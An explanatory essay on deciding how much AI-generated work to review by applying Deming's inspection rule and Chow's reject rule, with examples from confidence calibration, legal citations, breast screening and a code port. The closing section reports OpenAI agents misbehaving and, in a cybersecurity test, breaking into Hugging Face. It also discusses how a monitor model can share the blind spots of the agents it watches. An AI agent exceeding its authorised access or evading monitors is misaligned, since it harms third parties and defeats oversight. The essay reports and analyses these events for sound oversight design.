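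Clustered errors make a single chart for all the work misleading, because a sample that happens to include many items of a bad type will cross the limit even if nothing has changed. Separate charts for each type solve this, but each chart then covers fewer items. Every point also needs to be labelled with the model version, prompt and settings, so that the company can start a new baseline after a known change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for AI agents that keep learning, and treats monitoring as detecting when the distribution of results changes.

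A sample of ordinary work shows that the error rate has changed but not why. To find the cause, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. If the results get worse on the fixed set, something in the AI system has changed. If they get worse only on fresh work, the tasks have probably changed.

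A fixed set has to be large to detect small changes. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of the items right and the company wants to notice a fall to 77%. If the company treats the two runs as independent samples, it needs about 2,900 items for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Comparing the results item by item can reduce this number. *RADE* proposes a simpler statistic, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. People can then review those requests, but the statistic misses an answer that has gone from right to wrong.

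*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests setting a limit on breakage for each kind of risk in advance, then running every test item several times and acting when a result exceeds the limit. But according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of their AI output in production beyond basic error rates and response times.

If a company does none of this, its supply may be in what Deming called a state of chaos without anyone knowing. Between changes, the rate may be steady enough for the rule to work, but the company has to estimate it again after each change, and it may not hear about some of them.

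### Items that differ: Chow's rule

So far, a group of items has shared one defect rate. If someone could give each item its own trustworthy probability of being defective, e, the company could apply Deming's comparison to each item separately. Reviewing it costs k1, and releasing it costs an average of e·k2, so the company should review the item if

e > k1/k2

In a batch of 1,000 items, suppose 900 have a 0.5% chance of a defect and 100 have a 20% chance. With k1 at $3 and k2 at $100, checking none costs an average of $2,450 and checking all costs $3,000. Checking only the 100 risky items costs $300, and defects among the others cost an average of $450, for a total of $750. Although only a tenth of the items are inspected, this is still the all-or-none rule, applied separately to two groups with different defect rates.

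Computer scientists call the same inequality Chow's rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems that may "reject" an item, or decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that the system should reject when the expected loss from its answer is greater than the cost of rejecting. If a wrong answer costs k2, rejecting costs k1 and the system's best answer is wrong with probability e, the system should reject when e·k2 is greater than k1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the comparison to AI answers. An answer with a 30% chance of a fault should go to a person if review costs 20% of the loss the fault would cause, but not if it costs 40%.

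The threshold is higher when reviewers leave some errors uncorrected. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that an item still has a probability r of being wrong after review, so review is worthwhile if e is greater than k1/k2 + r. With the costs above and r at 2%, the threshold rises from 3% to 5%.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimates can make Chow's single threshold worse than separate thresholds for different classes of item. The obvious source for e is the AI model, since anyone can prompt a language model for a confidence estimate on its answer.

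### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents fix problems in large programs and asked a second agent running on the same model how likely each fix was to be correct. Sánchez recorded the confidence of models that read values from images of charts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers newer models on an odd and very hard task, naming the author of a text.

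| Source and model | Task | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 11 models | Mixed questions | 88% | 79% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% |
| Sánchez, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 98% | 84% |
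| Sánchez, Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89% | 97% |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Gemini 4 Argon | Naming authors | 22% | 15% |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming authors | 15% | 17% |

Overconfidence costs more than underconfidence when missed errors are expensive. Suppose the break-even error rate is 3%. A company that trusted Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence on the charts would expect about 2% errors and check nothing, losing almost $16 an answer when checking everything would cost $3. If it trusted Claude Fable 5's average confidence, it would expect about 11% errors and check everything for $3 an answer, when checking nothing would lose $2.90 on average.

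Newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, did worst, at 0.367.

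Models' stated confidence is least accurate on hard questions, which most need review. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict how long a person would live and to give the chance that the prediction was within a certain number of years. For the harder target of one year, the models were overconfident, stating an average chance of 34% when the true chance was 10%. For the easier target of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 81% when the true chance was 92%.

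Many stated confidences are also too coarse to use with a low break-even rate. In the same study, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, it will state 100% both for an item with a 0.1% risk and for one with a 2% risk. With a break-even rate of 1%, the company should release the first and review the second, but both have the same stated confidence.

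A company can correct a consistently overconfident model by comparing its past confidence with its past results, but this only helps if the model was more confident in good work than in bad. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed finished work scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at telling good fixes from bad, where 0.5 is guessing. After correction, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates matched its success rate almost exactly. But it succeeded on only 35% of the tasks, and its confidence barely distinguished successes from failures, so the corrected estimates would give nearly every fix a similar chance of being wrong. The company would then have only a single defect rate to go on, which in this case means checking everything.

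Reviewing agents did somewhat better when asked to look for bugs than when asked whether the fix was correct. The share of failed fixes they rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell more on failed fixes than on good ones, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

Telling a model what an error costs, so that it can decide what to send for review, can also change the probabilities it reports. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers. When the prompt stated a high error cost, the reported probabilities changed, and the reviewers' decisions led to a larger loss than rejecting every piece of code would have. The loss fell for all four when the prompt stated equal costs and ordinary software applied the high-cost threshold to the reported probabilities. At that threshold, however,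 at most 2.25% of the code would have gone through.

### Using confidence as a label

A company can use a model's confidence without trusting it. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models, but its average confidence on a set of questions with images was still 10 points above its accuracy. The researchers therefore used confidence only to sort answers into groups, and people checked a random sample from each group to measure its accuracy. A company can treat these groups like the task types in the example with the 50 types, comparing each group's measured error rate with k1/k2, whatever confidence the model reported.

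*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a similar method for reading invoices and forms. The operator sets a maximum error rate for items that skip review, then uses items with known answers to find the confidence threshold that keeps errors below that rate. People review every item under the threshold.

Both methods have to be tested separately for each model. According to *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), GPT-4o's stated confidence never exceeded 0.9 when it labelled teaching materials, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person. Gemini Flash's stated confidence was 0.7 or higher for over 91% of its labels, and below 0.9 it barely predicted whether people would agree with the label.

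Other signals can work better than stated confidence. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems again and used the agreement between its solutions, along with similar automatic checks, to decide which answers to release. They measured how often each check agreed with right and wrong answers on a small set of problems with known results. The method released 76.1% of the answers with an error rate below 1.5%, more than could be released at that error rate using the model's own confidence. The method might do worse on work like Mehta's programming tasks, where models tended to repeat the same wrong solution.

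Some evidence suggests that models contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers could read well-calibrated estimates of accuracy from the models' internal activity, but these were almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence. Adjusting the models to bring the two together reduced the error. A customer who can only send questions to a commercial model can't do this.

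### How many clean items make a known rate

Deming's comparison needs a value of p, and when defects are rare a company may have found none at all. If the true rate is p and the items are independent, the chance that n items are all clean is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if n items in a row are clean, the company can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a certain complication and might conclude that they never would.

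For work with a break-even error rate of 3%, 100 clean items are enough to show that review isn't worthwhile. At $3 each, checking them costs $300. But if an error costs 10,000 times as much as a review, the company needs 30,000 clean items, and it may fail that test even if its AI is good enough. If the true error rate is one in 20,000, half the break-even rate, the chance of 30,000 clean items in a row is only 22%. If one item is defective, the company needs about 47,000 items in total for the same confidence.

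The reviews also prevent escapes while the company is counting errors, so they pay for themselves if the true rate is above break-even. If the rate is close to zero, the company will have spent money on 30,000 reviews mainly to find out that they were unnecessary.

The bound also requires independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. AI work often fails to meet these conditions. If the 30,000 items belong to 50 task types and a flaw spoils a whole type at once, the record shows only that 50 types were clean. By the same rule of three, up to 6% of new types could still be bad. A company that reviews 1,000 items a month needs two and a half years to reach 30,000, and each change to the model or the prompt calls the earlier results into question.

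Finally, reviewers have to judge the items correctly. If they recognise only 30% of defects, 30,000 items in which they find no defects show that p is below one in 3,000, and the company needs 100,000 such items to show that it is below one in 10,000. A manager can therefore learn the defect rate in an afternoon for work where errors do little harm, but will probably never have evidence that skipping review is safe for work where one error could ruin the company.

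### Defects nobody can recognise at the time

Some defects are undetectable at the time of review. An investment report may rest on an assumption that fails next year, and a program may contain a weakness that nobody yet knows how to exploit. More hours of review won't catch such defects.

Defects that a reviewer would miss cancel out of the decision, as replacement costs did in Deming's proof, but a manager who learns the defect rate from later complaints may count them by mistake. Suppose that 2% of items have a defect that a reviewer would notice and another 2% have one that shows only after a year. If reviewing an item costs $3 (k1) and releasing a defective one costs $100 (k2), releasing everything costs an average of $4 an item. Reviewing everything costs $5 an item, $3 for the review and $2 for the hidden defects it misses. A manager who sees complaints about 4% of items and compares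 that with the break-even rate of 3% will review everything and lose $1 an item. The hidden defects cost $2 an item under either policy, and only better work, less damage per defect or not using the AI would reduce that.

A reviewer's ability to recognise a defect may depend on the information available. The caching bug that made Anthropic's coding assistant lose its reasoning got past several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes with access to all the relevant code, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

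AI agents that work in business software show a similar gap. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), the software rejected badly formed entries but accepted actions that broke company policy or reflected poor choices. The agents almost always reported success, and the researchers found the errors only by checking the results separately. An employer who relied only on error messages would record this work as error-free.

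Sánchez proposes that AI systems attach a "receipt" to each claim, a reference to the evidence it is based on. A reviewer who looks up the source can then recognise an invented fact, but the receipt doesn't help with a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

Hidden defects also distort the tools used to measure the defect rate. A control chart stays within its limits if reviewers can't see the defects that have become more common. A company that calibrates an AI's confidence against its reviewers' verdicts will count every defect they missed as a correct answer, so the calibrated probabilities of being correct will be too high for the kinds of error that people fail to notice.

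## What can be done when full review costs too much and no review is too risky?

Deming's rule identifies the cheaper of two policies, but a company may be unable to afford either. In an example Deming gave in New Delhi, better supervision and some physical changes raised the calculated best workload from 60 to 180 items per inspector per day. A plant with 1,800 items a day would have needed 30 inspectors before the changes and ten afterwards.

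Deming agreed that the first calculation was right for the conditions at the time, but said it "did not tell us that we had to accept those circumstances". He did not give the cost of the changes or say which one helped most, so the example can't be used to predict what another company could achieve.

### Changing p, k1 and k2

Suppose 4% of a company's AI work is defective, a review costs $20 and an escaped defect costs $400. The break-even defect rate is 5%, so the company should check nothing and lose an average of $16 an item. The table shows the effect of halving each of the three numbers in turn, assuming reviewers catch every defect.

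| Change | Check none | Check all |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | $20 |
| Defect rate falls to 2% | $8 | $20 |
| Review cost falls to $10 | $16 | $10 |
| Escape cost falls to $200 | $8 | $20 |
| All three | $4 | $10 |

A company that reviews everything gains almost nothing from a better AI model until it stops reviewing, because it still pays $20 to review each item when the defect rate falls to 2%. It saves money only if someone repeats the calculation after the model improves.

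Lowering p usually means finding a cause that many items share. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents and traced one kind of misbehaviour to the wording of their developer prompt, the agents' standing instructions. After OpenAI reworded the prompt, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. Reviewers working case by case could have corrected each incident without removing the cause.

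A company can lower k1 by splitting long items into short ones, or by having the AI attach its sources so reviewers don't have to search for them. Telling reviewers to hurry can also lower k1, but they may miss more defects. If the review cost falls to $10 but reviewers now catch only half of the defects, checking everything costs $18 an item, which is still more than checking nothing.

The cost of a missed mistake depends partly on the order of the work. Deming described a skilled worker who placed the stencils for printing figures on instrument dials. A bad imprint was expensive because the company printed the dials after calibrating the instruments. If it could have printed them first, a mistake would have ruined only a dial. An employer can rearrange an AI agent's work in the same way. The agent can prepare payments that go out at the end of the day, or move files to a recoverable folder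 instead of deleting them. Many mistakes then take only a few minutes to fix.

The company can also release less work. Discarding work was an option in the earlier calculations, and at these costs an item worth less than $16 should not go out under either policy.

### Staged release

A software company can give a new version to a small share of its users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Let x be the share of users in the first stage and d the chance that a defect comes to light there. If the harm is proportional to the number of users affected, the average escape cost becomes

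d·x·k2 + (1 − d)·k2

If the first stage includes 5% of users and has a 90% chance of revealing a defect, the escape cost falls from $400 to $58. The average loss from releasing everything unreviewed then falls from $16 to $2.32 an item, and the break-even defect rate rises from 5% to about 34%. If the first stage reveals only 30% of defects, the escape cost is $286 and the average loss is $11.44 an item.

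The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 500 users has a 39% chance of including someone who encounters it. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 users, by the rule of three. Those users also have to report the fault, or the software has to record it.

Staged release does little when a single failure causes the full harm, as with a leaked customer list or a wrong diagnosis. A first stage that lasts a week also can't reveal a defect that takes a year to appear.

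### A machine check before the human one

A machine can look at every item and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Let m be the cost of the machine check, s the share of defective items that it flags, and f the share of good items that it flags by mistake. If people then find every defect among the flagged items, the average cost per item is

m + [p·s + (1 − p)·f]·k1 + p·(1 − s)·k2

Suppose the machine costs 10 cents an item and flags 5% of the good items. The other costs are as before.

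| Policy | Machine | Human review | Escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | – | – | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| People review all | – | $20.00 | – | $20.00 |
| Machine first, catches 80% | $0.10 | $1.60 | $3.20 | $4.90 |
| Machine first, catches 40% | $0.10 | $1.28 | $9.60 | $10.98 |
| Machine first, catches none | $0.10 | $0.96 | $16.00 | $17.06 |

The machine that catches 80% of defects flags 8% of the items, and 40% of those are defective. Of the rest, 0.87% are defective. The break-even rate of 5% lies between these two rates, so by Deming's rule the company should review every flagged item and none of the others.

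The reviewers will also miss some defects. If they catch 70% of those in the flagged items, the machine-first policy costs $8.74 an item, still far below $16. They may do better than they would on unsorted work, because Epping and colleagues found that people miss a smaller percentage of defects when defects are common, and flagging raises the defect rate in the items they check from 4% to 40%.

At these costs, a machine check beats checking nothing if it catches more than about 7% of the defects. Its accuracy also determines when people have to review everything. Reviewing the unflagged items becomes worthwhile once an escape costs more than $2,300 with the 80% machine, or $780 with the 40% machine. If an escape costs $1,500, a company that mistakes the 40% machine for the 80% one would leave the unflagged items unreviewed and lose about $18 on each.

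### Errors that the producer and the checker share

The machine might catch only 40% of the defects if it is a language model checking another language model's work, because two models that both get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened on 42% of the questions that both models got wrong, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a link between them.

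Kim and colleagues also tested how this affects an AI judge. They took the most accurate model from each company and graded the other models against its answers. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A company that estimates its defect rate with an AI reviewer could therefore get a figure that is much too low. But this judge only compared multiple-choice answers. A reviewer that runs a program or reads the underlying documents can find mistakes it would have made itself.

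Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it. As models improve and their remaining errors become harder for people to see, people may rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers share more of the errors.

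Shared errors also reduce the value of a second machine check. Suppose the company adds another 10-cent check that also catches 80% of the defects and flags 5% of the good items. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, together they catch 96% of the defects and the cost falls from $4.90 to $3.48. If the second check catches only a quarter of the defects the first one missed, the cost instead rises to $5.15, because people have more false alarms to review. The second check has to catch at least a third of them to pay for itself.

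Asking several similar models is a weak safeguard for the same reason. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, consulting all three models was only marginally more informative than consulting one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better individual models, or answers grounded in source documents, rather than relying on consensus among models. A program that runs the code, looks up a citation or compares an invoice with the bank record is less likely to repeat a language model's mistake, because it uses different information.

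### Why some unflagged items still need a check

The company knows the machine's detection rate only if someone checks items the machine did not flag. Suppose the rate falls from 80% to 40% after an update. The reviewers, who see only flagged items, now find 160 defects in every 10,000 items instead of 320. The AI seems to be making fewer errors, and the company learns of the missed defects only through complaints.

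People therefore have to review a random sample of unflagged items. In a sample of 500, they would expect about four defects if the machine catches 80% of defects, and about 13 if it catches 40%. If the company investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect a machine that catches only 40% about 89% of the time. The sample costs $10,000, and each review on its own costs more than it saves. But if the sample leads the company to restore the machine's accuracy, the company saves about $6 on each later item and recovers the $10,000 within 1,650 items.

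In 1971, Deming listed re-inspecting small samples among the statistical methods for making inspection more reliable. Re-inspecting a sample can also show that a machine check works badly in a new setting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an external test of a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

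Reviewers may also need the practice. In a study described in the same review, the rate at which physicians working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study compared the periods before and after, so other changes may explain the drop.

### Court filings: check every citation

A lawyer who uses AI to draft a brief can quickly check whether each cited case exists. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after they submitted cases invented by ChatGPT and stood by them when the court questioned the citations. Losing clients could cost a firm far more, and as in the earlier example, the firm may never learn why a client left.

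Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with a 1% chance of being invented, and looking one up costs $10 of a lawyer's time. One invented case is enough to bring the $5,000 fine.

| Citations checked | Cost of checking | Chance of a fine | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 26% | $1,301 |
| 15 | $150 | 14% | $850 |
| All 30 | $300 | 0% | $300 |

Full checking is the cheapest policy here, and would be even with a much better model. At one invented citation in 500, checking none would still cost about $292 in fines, not counting any lost clients. A computer can do most of the checking by searching a legal database, which brings k1 close to zero.

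Checking whether a real case supports the argument costs more, because a lawyer has to read the case. At $150 a case, reading all 30 would cost $4,500. A firm might reasonably look up every citation but closely read only the cases its argument depends on.

### Breast screening: one reader for most, two for some

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need the second reader. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for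 scores of 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious areas in the image.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that the AI group required 61,248 readings and the standard group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2%. That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Radiologists also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

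The main question was how many cancers the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or 82 and 93 cases according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

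Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both. So AI saved work with no measurable loss of quality, and probably a gain. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so we can't separate the effect of giving fewer mammograms a second reader from the effect of pointing radiologists to suspicious areas. It also involved only one reading centre and mostly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

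The first reading is a full inspection, and the second is a spot check of the mammograms the AI selects. The researchers had good reason to keep the first reader. In earlier studies, the same AI version gave its top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, so it was much weaker on the cancers that people had also missed. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A programme that skipped the human reading for scores of 1 to 9 would also miss the cancers that radiologists now find in that group.

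The trial had its own staged release. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked the AI group's cancer detection rate against a safety minimum of 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1, so they continued. They could also count missed cancers directly, because these eventually come to doctors' attention. Most people who use AI's work have no such follow-up, so they need the random sample instead.

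Denmark's breast screening programme used AI to reduce radiologists' reading by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that makes the screening decision for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease.

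### The Bun port: machines read everything, people read part

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, owned by Anthropic since December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of the AI model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

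The resulting change added more than a million lines. If a person can review 400 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 63 working weeks. At $100 an hour, that review would cost roughly $250,000, more than the change cost to write.

Sumner used machine checks on everything instead. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. This keeps reviewers from following the author's argument, but it doesn't remove the blind spots they share with the author because both are the same model. The compiler and the test suite are more independent. Bun's tests were already written in another language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version as they had on the old one. On Linux there were about 60,000 tests with almost 1.4 million separate checks, and Sumner merged the change only after all of them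 passed on six platforms. He also read much of the code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

The Rust version was not fully released when it was merged. Anthropic's coding assistant began using it a month later, on 17 June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this on his own computer in July, when the Rust version was otherwise available only as a "canary", a preview for users willing to try it.

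Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before and broke in the Rust version, and says all have been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from release versions, so the program worked in test builds and failed for users. A person or model comparing the two versions line by line can easily miss such a fault. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

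These figures come from an employee of the company that sells the model, and the 19 regressions are only those found so far. But the mixture makes sense for this work because the old program provided a standard for correct behaviour, machine checks were cheap, and the company could fix most faults after preview users reported them. A new program without an existing test suite would have no such standard to check against, so its developers would have less reason to leave most of it unread.

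### Monitoring AI agents: machines watch, people see the alerts

OpenAI says it aims to have machines monitor all its workloads in which a model can use tools. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a plan for more monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents already covers 99.9% of their traffic, according to IT Brief UK, and people see only the interactions that look problematic.

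AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months. It sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people, many of them from deliberate tests, and gave no alerts of the highest severity. At five minutes each, ten million runs would take about 400 people a year to review, so people could not realistically have checked every run. Checking nothing would be reckless because the agents can run commands and reach other computers.

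The absence of severe alerts is weaker evidence than it seems, because an OpenAI model was monitoring other OpenAI models and could share their blind spots. The monitor outperformed employees' own reports of suspicious behaviour, but neither source reveals incidents that both missed. The monitor also examined actions after the agents had taken them, and an alert can't undo a deletion. OpenAI's long-term plan is to evaluate actions before they are taken and block dangerous ones, which would lower the escape cost.

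An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The main part of the attack began on 8 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of the agents' reasoning and the tools they use.

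More monitoring helps little if people ignore the results. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers follow up on only half the flags from the machine that catches 80% of defects. The average cost rises from $4.90 to $10.50 an item, about the same as with a machine that catches only 40%.
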